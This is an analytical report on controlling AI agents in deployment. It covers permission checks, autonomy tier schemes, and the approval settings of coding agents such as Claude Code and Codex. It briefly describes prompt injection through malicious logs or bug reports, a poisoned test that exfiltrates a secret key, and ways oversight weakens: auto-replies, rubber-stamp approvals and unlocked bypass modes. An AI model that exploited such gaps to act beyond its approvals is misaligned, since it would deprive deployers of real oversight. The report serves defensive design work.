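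Systems also need to check permission at each call, because a decision made at the start of a task can become outdated. In another Five Eyes scenario, an agent that handles support tickets uses an outside company's scheduling component, which received broad access at start-up without a proper review. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on its earlier authorisation, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend having a central service decide on every request and separating agents so that one breach doesn't spread.

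Checking each call separately can miss a harmful sequence, such as reading a customer's file and then emailing it to a supplier. The service that allows or blocks calls therefore needs to track what the agent has already read, as Waghmare and Sufi's guard does.

These checks should run outside the model, as close as possible to the action they limit. OpenAI wants payment systems to enforce spending limits and code repositories to block unsafe changes. It says another AI model can review requests and recommend escalation, but should not be the only protection against actions that must never happen automatically. It also warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate tasks. A credential may keep working after the agent stops, and work under way may continue after someone revokes the credential.

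### Should narrowing come before approvals?

There is a good case for narrowing permissions first, because a tool that can't send email won't send it however many malicious requests it receives, while a human reviewer's attention varies. Where limits are less reliable, IMDA suggests adding monitoring or human review.

Narrowing an agent's permissions also makes the remaining approvals more useful. Suppose an employee has an hour a day to review 400 refunds, or nine seconds each. If the payment tool can pay only the original card and never more than the purchase price, the retailer might safely let most refunds through and send just 20 unusual ones for approval. The employee would then have three minutes for each.

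Some work suits this approach well. IMDA describes how Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth. The agents extract information, draft text and check it, and they start only when a predefined workflow calls them. They can't decide whether to accept a customer, and staff validate the final memo. The bank could set these limits in advance because it already knew the steps. The case study shows that the design is workable, but it gives no figures for errors or security incidents, so it doesn't show how much safer the design is.

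Permissions are harder to limit for open-ended work. An engineer who asks an agent to find out why a sales system keeps failing can't know which logs, servers or settings the agent will need. IMDA notes that authorisation systems usually have fixed scopes, but agents in complex situations may need permissions that change with the context. Overly narrow permissions would stop the agent repeatedly. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools.

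OpenAI's solution is for the agent to pause when a task needs more permissions than it has and request a time-limited extension. This keeps the agent's starting access small, but the engineer has to approve each extension. If the agent asks for a new permission every few minutes, the engineer may start approving requests without reading them, which would defeat the purpose of narrowing permissions.

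But an organisation can limit the effects of a task without predicting its steps. The agent investigating the sales system doesn't need to email outsiders, delete backups or grant access to anyone. It could start with read-only access to the relevant systems and propose a repair. The engineer could then approve the repair once, which would give the agent permission to change only the affected setting. This requires far fewer approvals than asking at every step. The agent's read access still needs limits, since logs can contain passwords and customers' data.

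If a model reads a malicious log entry before deciding which permissions the task needs, the attacker can influence that decision. The organisation should therefore set the outer limits on permissions from the engineer's request, before the agent reads any untrusted text, and let only a person or fixed rules extend them.

Some tasks require an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and external action in an unpredictable order. An agent negotiating with a new supplier, for example, might need to read the supplier's emails, consult confidential budgets and send offers. The company can cap the price and restrict which budgets the agent sees, but an offer within the cap could still reveal the company's negotiating position. A person therefore needs to approve the offers or do the negotiating.

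## Can autonomy tiers be defined precisely enough?

A company can usually tell whether an agent needs approval for one named action, such as paying a supplier. Placing the whole agent in a single tier is much harder, because most agents do several kinds of work under different amounts of supervision. Vague tiers may do little harm if a company uses them only to discuss its agents, but vagueness matters more when the tier determines which controls an agent must have.

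### What a tier needs before it can carry requirements

A tier that determines controls has to meet five requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observable criteria | An assessor can check the deciding facts in settings, code or logs | "High autonomy", with no statement of what counts as high |
| One tier per case | The rules place every agent in exactly one tier | An agent matches half the description of two tiers |
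| Agreement | Different assessors with the same facts choose the same tier | A vendor chooses Tier 1 and its customer chooses Tier 3 |
| Consistent relation to risk | Agents in higher tiers generally have greater expected harm | An agent that sorts photos unattended ranks above one that pays salaries with approval |
| Stability | The tier stays correct until the next review, or a known event triggers a new one | Someone switches off an approval step the day after the review |

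Improving a tier definition in one way can make it worse in another. Assessors could easily agree on how many tools an agent has, but that number is a poor measure of the damage the agent could do. Asking whether an agent "could cause serious harm" gets much closer to risk, but assessors are much more likely to disagree about the answer. Adding tiers allows finer distinctions but also creates more boundaries where an agent's tier is unclear.

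### One coding agent, three AWS scopes

Suppose a software company has an agent that fixes bugs. A scheduler starts it at two each morning. Without asking anyone, the agent reads the company's code and bug reports, edits a copy of the code, and tests it in a sandbox. It can't publish the new code until an engineer approves it.

This agent has features of three of the four AWS scopes.

| Scope | What fits | What doesn't fit |
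|---|---|---|
| 2 | A person approves the action that matters most | A person should start the agent, and it should act alone only to read or analyse data |
| 3 | It edits and runs code without approval, and the schedule could count as an "upstream human-managed workflow" | Agents in this scope change connected systems without further approval |
| 4 | It starts on a schedule, which AWS gives as an example of self-directed behaviour | It can't finish its main task without a person |

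The case for Scope 2 depends partly on which AWS description the company uses. In its longer guide, AWS requires approval at Scope 2 for "all actions of consequence". An edit to a disposable copy of the code arguably has no consequence, so the agent could qualify. In its shorter overview, AWS requires approval for all changes, and the agent makes hundreds of changes a night without approval.

The choice affects which controls the company would find in the guide.

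| Control | Listed at |
|---|---|
| Verify the identity of the person who approves | Scope 2 |
| Enforce the approval step in software | Scope 2 |
| Isolate the agent in a container and sandbox its tool calls | Scope 3 |
| Authenticate the agent itself | Scope 3 |
| Detect unusual behaviour and contain the agent automatically | Scope 4 |

The coding agent needs controls from more than one row group. If the company followed only the Scope 2 list, it might not isolate the tests, even though they run unattended overnight. If it followed only the list for Scope 3 or 4, it might overlook the security of the approval step, which is the only thing keeping faulty code off its live systems. Treating the lists as cumulative would avoid both gaps. The choice of scope would then mainly affect the company's workload, since Scope 4 would add behavioural monitoring that a small company might struggle to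 run.

Under the levels that Feng and colleagues propose, the agent's level depends on how the engineer handles its code in the morning. If she only accepts or rejects the code, she is an approver and the agent is at Level 4. If she comments and the agent revises its work, she is closer to a consultant, at Level 3. If she edits the code herself, she is a collaborator, at Level 2. Ordinary code review software allows all three, so the same agent could be at a different level each day. The user is also hard to identify. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but nobody makes one when the agent starts on a schedule at two in the morning, so the company would have to count the engineer who set the schedule as the user.

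It is also unclear which of IMDA's degrees of involvement fits the coding agent. The agent belongs in the second degree if publishing code is a "significant" step and in the third if it is one of the few "critical" ones. This matters less than the choice between AWS scopes because IMDA doesn't attach a list of controls to each degree.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Autonomy tiers can be ambiguous about what a person approves. An engineer at one company might approve each change to the code, while an engineer at another approves a plan to fix the ten oldest bugs and never sees the changes. Both companies could truthfully say that a human approves the agent's work. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (*Measuring AI agent autonomy*, 2025) ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They suggest the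 answer may depend on which actions need approval. A tier description would be easier to apply if it stated what the approver sees and what the agent may then do without asking again.

A system can also appear to have more human oversight than it does. Cihon and colleagues examined AutoGen, open-source software for building agents, which has a setting for how often an agent consults a person. When this is set to "always", the agent asks for input after every step, but a developer can also give it an automatic reply so that it continues after a delay if nobody answers. An assessor who checked only the setting would record constant oversight, even though the agent might run all night without a person responding. Another application might consult its user regularly through one agent while several agents the user never sees do most of the work.

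Even a person who does respond may not read what she approves. The tier should not depend on her attentiveness, because it would then change whenever she was tired or busy. A company could instead base the tier on what the software requires and separately check whether the approvals work, for example by planting faulty changes and counting how many the engineers catch.

Self-starting agents can also differ in risk depending on what starts them. The coding agent starts at a time an engineer chose. Another agent might start whenever a customer submits a bug report, which lets a stranger choose when it runs and some of the text it reads. That makes it more exposed to prompt injection, but both agents could count as self-starting under AWS's description of Scope 4. It would be more useful to ask who can start an agent and what they can send it.

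An agent's autonomy also varies by action and by mode. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied Feng and colleagues' levels to 30 widely used products and found that most span several levels. It places ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at Levels 1 to 3 while a business designs them, and at Level 5 once events such as a change in data trigger them automatically. A range describes these products more accurately than a single level, but a company can't look up one set of controls for "Levels 2 to 4".

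The names and numbers of the levels don't mean the same thing in every scheme either. *Defining AI Agents* compares several scales. In Morris and colleagues' scale, a "consultant" is a Level 2 AI system that helps when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human user of a Level 3 agent. The third level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is for systems that do most tasks alone but need a person for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues treat this level as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' Level 2, but it could equally describe Feng and colleagues' Level 4, where the user mainly approves consequential actions. A contract that required "Level 3 controls" would therefore need to name the scheme, and converting between schemes could change the requirements.

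### Do assessors agree?

No published study appears to have had independent assessors classify the same agents using AWS's scopes, Feng and colleagues' levels or IMDA's degrees of involvement. The closest evidence comes from Cihon and colleagues, who tested whether people can judge autonomy by reading an agent's code.

Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen. They gave each application one of three levels on five attributes, two about its possible impact and three about oversight. They checked specific settings, such as whether the agent may run code, whether it is isolated in a container, and how many exchanges it may have before it stops.

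The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall score was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial, but scores varied widely between attributes.

| Attribute | Least autonomous | Most autonomous | Kappa |
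|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | No limit on their interactions | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local computer | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |

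Agreement was lowest on what the agent can do, the part most closely related to its permissions. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or other software, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an agent can do.

The score of 0.30 may make the disagreement look worse than it was. In the final ratings, eight of the ten applications had the highest level for actions and two had the middle level. If raters had chosen levels at random in those proportions, two raters would have agreed 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A kappa of 0.30 would then mean about 78 per cent actual agreement. The same calculation gives about 84 per cent for human involvement. These are rough estimates, because each researcher's ratings may have differed from the final ones. But even 78 per cent agreement would be a problem if the rating decided whether an agent needed a sandbox,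 because two assessors would disagree on more than one agent in five.

Fleiss' kappa also treats all disagreements as equally serious, whether two raters are one level apart or at opposite ends of the scale. For ordered ratings from three or more raters, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that can give larger disagreements more weight. Alpha suits tiers better because placing an agent two tiers too low would usually leave out more controls than placing it one tier too low.

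The study shows that people can rate some parts of an agent's autonomy fairly consistently, but the researchers didn't combine the five attributes into an overall tier, so it doesn't show that people could agree on one. Three researchers working on the same project may also agree more easily than a vendor and a customer who have different interests and have never discussed the scheme.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives a more favourable figure, but not for autonomy levels alone. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and Staufer and colleagues report discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7 per cent. Those fields also include facts such as release dates and prices. The reviewers checked existing entries, which tends to produce more agreement than rating each product from scratch. Kevin Feng, one of the index's main authors, designed the levels, so the index doesn't test whether outsiders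 can apply them.

Some evidence also suggests that people disagree about when an agent needs human help. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people marked the points in recorded agent runs where someone should have intervened. Their agreement on location was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. One person marked two and a half times as many points as another. They were not assigning tiers, but any tier that depends on approval at "critical steps" could have the same problem. Assessors may agree on the definition and still disagree about which steps are critical, unless the company lists them.

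### Measuring autonomy from code and behaviour

Reading an agent's code is safer and takes less work than running it, and can reveal a missing sandbox before anyone uses the agent. But the code may not contain the controls that matter. For the coding agent, the rule that blocks unapproved code would probably be a setting in the company's code repository. An assessor who inspected only the agent's code could conclude that it never consults anyone. The assessor could also wrongly conclude that the agent needs approval to publish, if its code requests approval but its credentials let it publish without any. The assessor therefore also has to inspect the systems the agent connects to.

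Code inspection is also a poor guide to how an agent behaves in use. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it misses how an agent adjusts to its users and any behaviour that appears only in complex environments. Feng and colleagues make a similar objection and propose measuring how much help an agent needs, but they did not run that test.

Another option is to count how often people step in. *Defining AI Agents* lists a human intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct something. If the coding agent proposes 300 changes in a year and engineers correct six, the correction rate is 2 per cent. The low rate could mean that the agent does good work or that nobody checks it properly. Including approvals would raise the rate to 100 per cent, because every change needs one. A company would have to count approvals and corrections separately, and even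 then the counts would only describe how people supervised the agent last year, which doesn't establish what it can do without supervision.

Logs are more useful for checking specific claims. If the company says the agent can't publish without approval, the company can compare every published change with a record of who approved it. It can also try to publish an unapproved change and confirm that the repository rejects it. Neither check requires agreement on how autonomous the agent is overall.

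### What driving levels leave out

Many agent schemes borrow from the levels of driving automation in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. Its six levels run from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation).

J3016 is more precise than most agent schemes because it covers one task, driving on roads. Its levels depend on who does which parts of the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong (which SAE calls fallback), and whether the automation works only under certain conditions. The Level 3 example in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* is a feature for low speeds in heavy traffic on certain divided highways. The car does all the driving in those conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system handles the fallback itself.

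In an earlier edition, SAE International avoids the problem of inattentive supervisors by defining a person's "role" as what the system's design expects of her, which may differ from what she actually does. A driver who falls asleep does not turn a Level 3 feature into a Level 4 one. *Driving Automation Definitions* also points out that the levels apply to features and not to whole vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. One car can have a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 2 feature for faster roads.

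Agent schemes could adopt much of this. The coding agent's description could state that the agent works only on certain repositories, between two and six in the morning, and that it stops and discards its work if a test fails. This would replace a claim about the whole agent with conditions that someone can check.

SAE has had trouble defining the borders between its levels of automation, even though they cover a single task, driving. The 2021 revision clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. It recognised that some Level 3 features can handle a fallback automatically and that some Level 4 features may alert the people inside. An earlier research project, described in *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, developed a minimum set of functions for each level and a method for classifying features. Agents do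 thousands of different tasks, so the borders between their autonomy tiers are likely to need even more explanation.

J3016 also classifies automation without ranking its danger. A Level 4 shuttle that moves slowly around a closed campus may be much less dangerous than a Level 2 feature on a motorway. A scheme that copied the levels and attached stronger controls to each higher one would add the assumption that risk rises with automation, which isn't part of J3016.

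### Standards that grade harm instead

The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 26262, for turning risk into requirements. Engineers start with a particular hazardous event, such as a car braking without warning on a motorway. They rate the severity of possible injuries, the exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) and the controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm). A table converts the three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, or into a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. Level D has the strictest requirements for development and testing.

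In this approach, autonomy matters when it makes harm harder to prevent. If the coding agent could publish a faulty change to the payroll system, removing the engineer's approval would leave one fewer chance to stop a wrong salary payment, though it would not make the error more severe. For an agent that only changes the colours on a test website, removing approval would hardly matter. Under ISO 26262, engineers also assess a hazard without counting the system's own safety mechanisms. Doing the same for agents avoids confusion over whether "low-risk" describes an agent before or after someone adds controls.

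ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and its exposure rating reflects how often a driving situation occurs. This seriously limits the method's use for agents, because an attacker can choose the most damaging moment, however rare. An adaptation for agents would have to rate an attacker's access separately, for example by asking whether strangers can write the bug reports the agent reads.

US federal agencies use FIPS 199, a NIST standard from 2004, to decide which of NIST's control baselines a system needs. They separately rate the potential impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. The definitions are broad. Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one and high a severe or catastrophic one. A companion standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings, and NIST's SP 800-53B lists a control baseline for each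 level.

These categories are hardly more precise than many autonomy tiers, since two officials could easily disagree about whether a week without payroll would be "serious" or "severe". The scheme is still workable partly because the baseline is only a starting point. SP 800-53B allows agencies to tailor it by removing controls that don't apply, substituting others and adding more, if they record their reasons. An agency running the coding agent on a payroll system could start with the payroll baseline and add a sandbox and protection for approvals.

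| Precedent | What people grade | Factors | How requirements follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 | A driving feature | Roles in driving and fallback, and operating conditions | They don't: laws and other standards set them |
| ISO 26262 | A hazardous event | Severity, exposure and controllability | Each integrity level has its own requirements |
| FIPS 199 and SP 800-53B | An information system | Impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability | A baseline, which the agency then tailors |

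The two precedents that lead to requirements both start from harm, and neither has a general scale of autonomy. Tailoring reduces the damage from an imprecise category, but it also makes it less certain that similar agents will get similar controls. A company under pressure to launch could use tailoring to remove expensive controls, so the written reasons and an independent approver matter.

### The military's case against levels

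The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, rejected autonomy levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It argued that they focused designers on the machine when the important question was how people and machines should share the work. A system can also be at several levels at once, because people may control some functions while software handles others, and the division can change during a mission. The Board recommended that the department stop debating levels and that designers instead examine which decisions to delegate, to whom and at which stage of a mission, and make the trade-offs explicit.

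The coding agent poses the same problem on a small scale. It works alone while testing but needs a person's approval before publishing, so a single autonomy level would either overstate its freedom to publish or understate its freedom to run code. The company would do better to ask which decisions the engineer keeps.

The Board was writing about designing unmanned military systems, whose developers can spend years studying each function. A retailer with 40 agents and two security engineers can't do that. It needs a quick way to identify the agents that deserve attention, and a rough tier may be enough for that. The Board's argument is much stronger against using that tier to choose the final controls.

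### Repair 1: rate each action

A company can set an autonomy level for each of an agent's actions instead of assigning the whole agent to one tier. Reavis raises this possibility when he asks whether a system might have Level 3 autonomy for some actions and Level 1 for others. For the coding agent, a short table could list the level for each action.

| Action | Who decides | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
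| Start work | An engineer, through the schedule | Only named engineers can change the schedule, and each run has a time limit |
| Read code and bug reports | The agent | Access only to the repositories it needs, with passwords and keys removed |
| Edit and test code | The agent | A sandbox with no route to live systems or the internet |
| Publish code | An engineer | The repository rejects unapproved code, and each approval covers one exact version |

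The argument over Scopes 2, 3 and 4 no longer matters, because the company can check each row directly. If the company later lets the agent publish small changes on its own, it needs to reconsider only the last row. The same action may also need different answers in different workflows, since publishing to a test website could need no approval while publishing to payroll does. The agent would then need separate credentials for the two jobs. Otherwise, it could use its website credentials to change payroll without approval.

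The main drawback is the work involved. A company with 30 agents that each perform eight kinds of action has 240 decisions to make and keep up to date. Its software also has to enforce them, but some products offer only a single permission that covers reading, editing and publishing.

Actions are not always easy to separate, either. "Run tests" can cover many actions, because a test can contain any code, including code that deletes files or contacts an outside server. The company has to rate running tests by the worst thing the sandbox allows. Separate ratings can also miss harmful combinations, so someone still has to examine the agent as a whole. For example, reading freely and testing freely may each look acceptable, but a malicious bug report could lead the agent to find a secret key and write a test that sends it to an attacker.

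### Repair 2: use a profile

A profile keeps several factors separate without listing every action. The five AutoGen attributes are one example, and Huang's two-factor grid is a simpler one. Two of the applications that Cihon and colleagues rated show what a single score would hide.

| Attribute | GPT-Academic | Composio |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3 | 3 |
| Environment | 3 | 3 |
| Orchestration | 3 | 1 |
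| Human involvement | 1 | 3 |
| Observability | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 11 |

Level 1 is the least autonomous and level 3 the most. GPT-Academic and Composio have nearly equal totals, but GPT-Academic always consults its user and Composio never does. GPT-Academic therefore needs controls that keep the consultation meaningful, while Composio needs controls that replace it, such as strict limits on what its agents can run.

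Five factors with three levels each allow 243 profiles, too many to write a separate baseline for each. A company could instead attach controls to individual factors. An agent that can run code would need a sandbox, one that starts without a request would need a time limit and an alarm, and one that relies on approval would need protection for the approval step. The coding agent would get all of these controls without anyone having to choose its scope.

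This approach is probably the best way to write requirements that apply to many agents, because each rule depends on a fact that an assessor can check. But assessors must agree on every factor to agree on the result, and the three researchers agreed much less about actions than about human involvement. Simple yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can run code at all, should be easier to judge than three levels of "impact". A profile also doesn't give executives and customers a single answer about how risky an agent is, which is one reason tiers remain popular.

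### Repair 3: take the highest applicable tier

The quickest solution is to place an agent in the highest tier that any of its features suggests. The coding agent would belong in Scope 4 because it starts itself. This rule settles cases where assessors agree on the facts but the tier descriptions overlap, and it makes underrating less likely. It doesn't help when assessors disagree about the facts, and one assessor's mistaken high rating is enough to raise the tier.

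The rule also puts too many agents at the highest level. It would put all ten AutoGen applications there except GraphRAG_Ollama, because the other nine each have at least one attribute rated 3. Liu and colleagues' classification tends to do the same.

Taking the highest AWS scope that fits could even remove a useful control, because the Scope 4 list doesn't mention enforcing approvals. The company would therefore have to add the controls from every lower scope that also fits. A similar rule causes less trouble in FIPS 200 because the high baseline generally contains the moderate baseline's controls.

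A more serious problem arises when the company wants to give the agent more freedom. The coding agent is already in Scope 4 because of its schedule. If the company removed the engineer's approval and let the agent publish straight to payroll, the agent would be much more dangerous, but it would stay in Scope 4 and the tier would require no new controls. To prevent this, the company would need a separate rule that nobody may remove an approval step without a fresh review of the action it protects.

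## Who is responsible when autonomy is set at deployment?

In many agent products, an engineer in a hurry or an administrator setting company-wide policy can remove an approval step with one command or menu click. The agent may then belong in a different tier, even though its name, model and tools are the same. This helps explain why Staufer and colleagues found that most of the products they studied span several autonomy levels.

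An autonomy setting determines which actions an agent may take without asking. A provider can test every setting it offers, but it can't know which one a deployer will use or what the agent will be able to access. The same coding agent might run on a disposable test machine at one company and on a laptop with the password to a customer database at another. The deployer knows the setting and what the agent can access, but usually knows much less about how the provider built and tested the agent.

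### The settings of two coding agents

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code's settings include three modes described in Anthropic's *Permission modes* and *Configure auto mode*.

| Mode | What happens to each action | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person reviews it | The reviewer's judgement |
| Auto | A classifier (software that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) replaces routine approvals | The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the trusted environment |
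| Bypass | It runs without approval, even if it changes protected folders | A prompt before the agent deletes the computer's root or home directory |

Anthropic tells users to keep bypass mode for isolated environments, such as a container or virtual machine, where the agent can't cause damage.

Codex has separate settings for what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, the agent by default has no network access and runs in a sandbox, usually limited to the developer's current workspace. A developer could therefore turn off approval requests but keep the sandbox, which would raise the agent's autonomy without enlarging its action space.

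| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A starting mode that depends on the customer's plan | Network off, a sandbox, and an approval policy |
| Most permissive choice | Bypass mode | Full access |
| Who can change the setting | The user, a project or the organisation | The user, even during a session, within any limits the organisation enforces |
| What an administrator can lock | Bypass and auto modes, by disabling them | The sandbox, approval policy and network access |

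Anthropic calls Manual mode "default" in configuration files, which can mislead an assessor because a session doesn't necessarily start in it. A company can make Manual the starting mode for everyone, but users may still be able to switch modes during a session. To prevent that, Anthropic provides settings that disable bypass and auto modes, and recommends putting them in the managed settings that an organisation controls. A project's starting mode also overrides the user's own, so a colleague who edits a shared project's settings could change the mode in which other people's sessions start.

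Codex administrators can enforce limits through a cloud service, device management software or a file on the computer. OpenAI combines these sources field by field, so an administrator who locks only the sandbox setting leaves the approval policy unlocked. OpenAI also warns that Codex gets unrestricted outbound access if a user turns on network access without also turning on the network policy.

OpenAI restricts its own staff's use of Codex more than the product requires. The configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* rules out full access by allowing only a read-only sandbox or one that can write to the workspace, and it requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar website. Customers may have good reasons to use full access, for example on a machine they erase after every job, but a company without such a reason could sensibly copy OpenAI's limits.

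### What guidance asks of each party

Automatic reviewers make it harder to apply the Five Eyes agencies' rule that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Claude Code's classifier decides which routine actions can go ahead, and Codex has a similar reviewer that follows a written policy. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, an individual user can write that policy, but the organisation's version takes precedence.

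The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, so they don't object to automatic checks as such. A company can follow both pieces of advice by listing the actions that always need a person's approval. Claude Code's auto mode applies such a rule before the classifier evaluates the action, so a request to publish code to the payroll system would still reach an engineer.

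The agencies advise developers and vendors to evaluate agents at different levels of autonomy, so a provider that tested only its default level would not have followed the advice. They also advise vendors and operators to make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. Because this second recommendation applies to both vendors and operators, the guidance doesn't settle who is at fault when a vendor ships an unsafe default and the operator leaves it unchanged.

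IMDA is clearer that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for them. It advises deployers to put each party's duties in the contract and to ask vendors for logs and a separate identity for each agent. If the vendor can't supply these, the deployer should consider restricting what the agent does.

IMDA also suggests letting users add their own limits to the organisation's, such as requiring approval for purchases above a chosen amount. Users can tighten the organisation's limits this way but not loosen them. Tencent's CodeBuddy, by contrast, lets a user or organisation choose a more permissive default for a low-risk project, such as a prototype without access to live systems. That choice is reasonable at first, but not if the prototype later gets passwords for live systems and nobody changes the setting.

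### Raising autonomy in stages

The Five Eyes agencies recommend starting with limited access and autonomy, then expanding both as operators come to understand the agent. They say operators should use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand, and should reduce both after failures. The agencies don't specify how much evidence justifies an increase or how serious a failure must be to reverse one.

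Singapore's GovTech agency introduced coding agents in stages, according to IMDA's case study. It gave its own employees Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, they could use the agents only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools. GovTech then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. Constant approvals were tiring the reviewers, so it also let users choose to run agents in sandboxes, where isolation replaced approval for some commands.

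A company needs a long record of supervised tasks to justify letting an agent act without approval. If the agent completes 300 tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 such tasks. Mistakes that reviewers caught must count as failures, because nobody will catch them once approvals end. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover a new kind of attack.

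### OpenClaw's permissive defaults

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant agent that works through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) identifies its default settings as a main source of risk. The agent inherits the privileges of whoever installs it. Unless that person turns on sandboxing, it can open every file they can, including those that hold its own access keys. OpenClaw therefore has a much larger action space on an administrator's account than on a restricted one.

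Connecting OpenClaw to a shared Slack channel can also let everyone in the channel give it instructions, even if the person who connected it wanted only to use it herself. IMDA says that accepting the risk of broader capabilities "should be an intentional decision", and CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* repeats the warning.

IMDA repeats its general advice on approval gates and code-enforced limits, and adds that the kill switch, network limits and logs should run on a separate layer that the agent can't change. Deployers should then test the controls, for example by asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and confirming that it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything.

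This advice leaves most of the work to the deployer. IMDA explains that OpenClaw began as a hobby project and launched with few security controls. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to it, including over 100 rated high and over 10 rated critical. A large company can build a separate control layer, but someone who installs a personal assistant in an evening probably won't. Safer defaults would protect that person even if they never read any guidance.

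### Separating capability from permission

Zheng and colleagues describe a procedure for choosing an agent's autonomy before deployment. Reviewers first rate what the agent is technically able to do, from C1 to C5. That rating caps the agent's Allowed Autonomy Level, which runs from A1 to A5. Reviewers then choose a level whose risk the organisation can accept. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

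| Allowed level | People's role | What the agent may do | Minimum capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | "Hands on" | Carry out one bounded task when called | C1: perception or simple reasoning |
| A2 | "Instructions on" | Give advice that people act on | C2: advanced reasoning |
| A3 | "Eyes on" | Carry out several steps under supervision | C3: planning and tool use |
| A4 | "Mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each action | C4: open-ended planning |
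| A5 | "Mind off" | Run operations under policies set in advance | C5: monitoring and adapting whole operations |

Zheng and colleagues applied the procedure to a data engineering agent in use at their company. They rated the agent as highly capable but held it to a lower allowed level. This shows that reviewers can use the procedure to reach a decision, but one application can't show that the decision prevented harm.

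As in Feng and colleagues' scheme, a better model doesn't by itself justify more autonomy. But an allowed level is only a policy until software enforces it. If a company limits its coding agent to A3 but leaves bypass mode available, any engineer can run the agent at A4.

A3 is also broad enough that approvals can be removed without changing the agent's level. An action at A3 must have approval, be reversible, or have some mitigation. An engineer could therefore switch off approval for repository edits, and the agent would stay at A3 as long as she kept supervising it. That may be safe for ordinary edits, but no one would know from the level alone to check whether the edits are reversible.

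### Attaching the tier to the deployment

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing each deployment instead of each product. A profile includes the model version, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner. The deployer then makes a testable claim that the agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, in a stated setting, with specified actions and controls. The claim expires after a limited time, or earlier if certain things change.

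The five tiers, T0 to T4, are useful for separating different ways of running a coding agent.

| How the company runs it | Tier |
|---|---|
| It suggests code, which an engineer enters | T0 |
| It makes one edit each time an engineer requests one | T1 |
| It fixes a whole bug, and an engineer approves every material action | T2 |
| It fixes the bug alone and asks for help when uncertain | T3 |
| It works without approval, inside limits that software enforces, and stops safely if it can't continue | T4 |
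| It works without approval and with full access to an engineer's laptop | None |

The last case fits no tier because T4, the highest, requires software to block actions outside the agent's limits. The company would have to add limits before it could claim T4, whereas many other schemes would already put this agent at the top of the scale.

Hsu and colleagues say a claimed tier also fails if the approval logs show that people accept requests reflexively. Suppose a company claims T2, but an engineer approves 200 requests in ten minutes, or one every three seconds. The setting still requires approval, but the engineer is probably not providing the oversight that T2 assumes. Speed alone isn't conclusive, since she may recognise routine commands quickly, so planted faults would be a better test.

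A profile can have one of three levels of assurance, depending on whether the deployer asserts the claim from its own records, tests the agent in its own environment, or has a qualified outsider run the tests. Vendor evidence can support the deployer's profile but can't replace it, because the vendor doesn't know how the deployer configured the agent.

Some organisations have too many agents to review individually. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees build agents on one platform. In a working draft circulated for comment, they propose a separate profile for such platforms, including a maximum autonomy tier that software enforces for every agent. If someone finds a way past the maximum, the profiles of all the agents that depend on it become void. Voiding them all is correct because the agents share the weakness, but the bank would then have to stop thousands of agents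 at once or run them without valid profiles.

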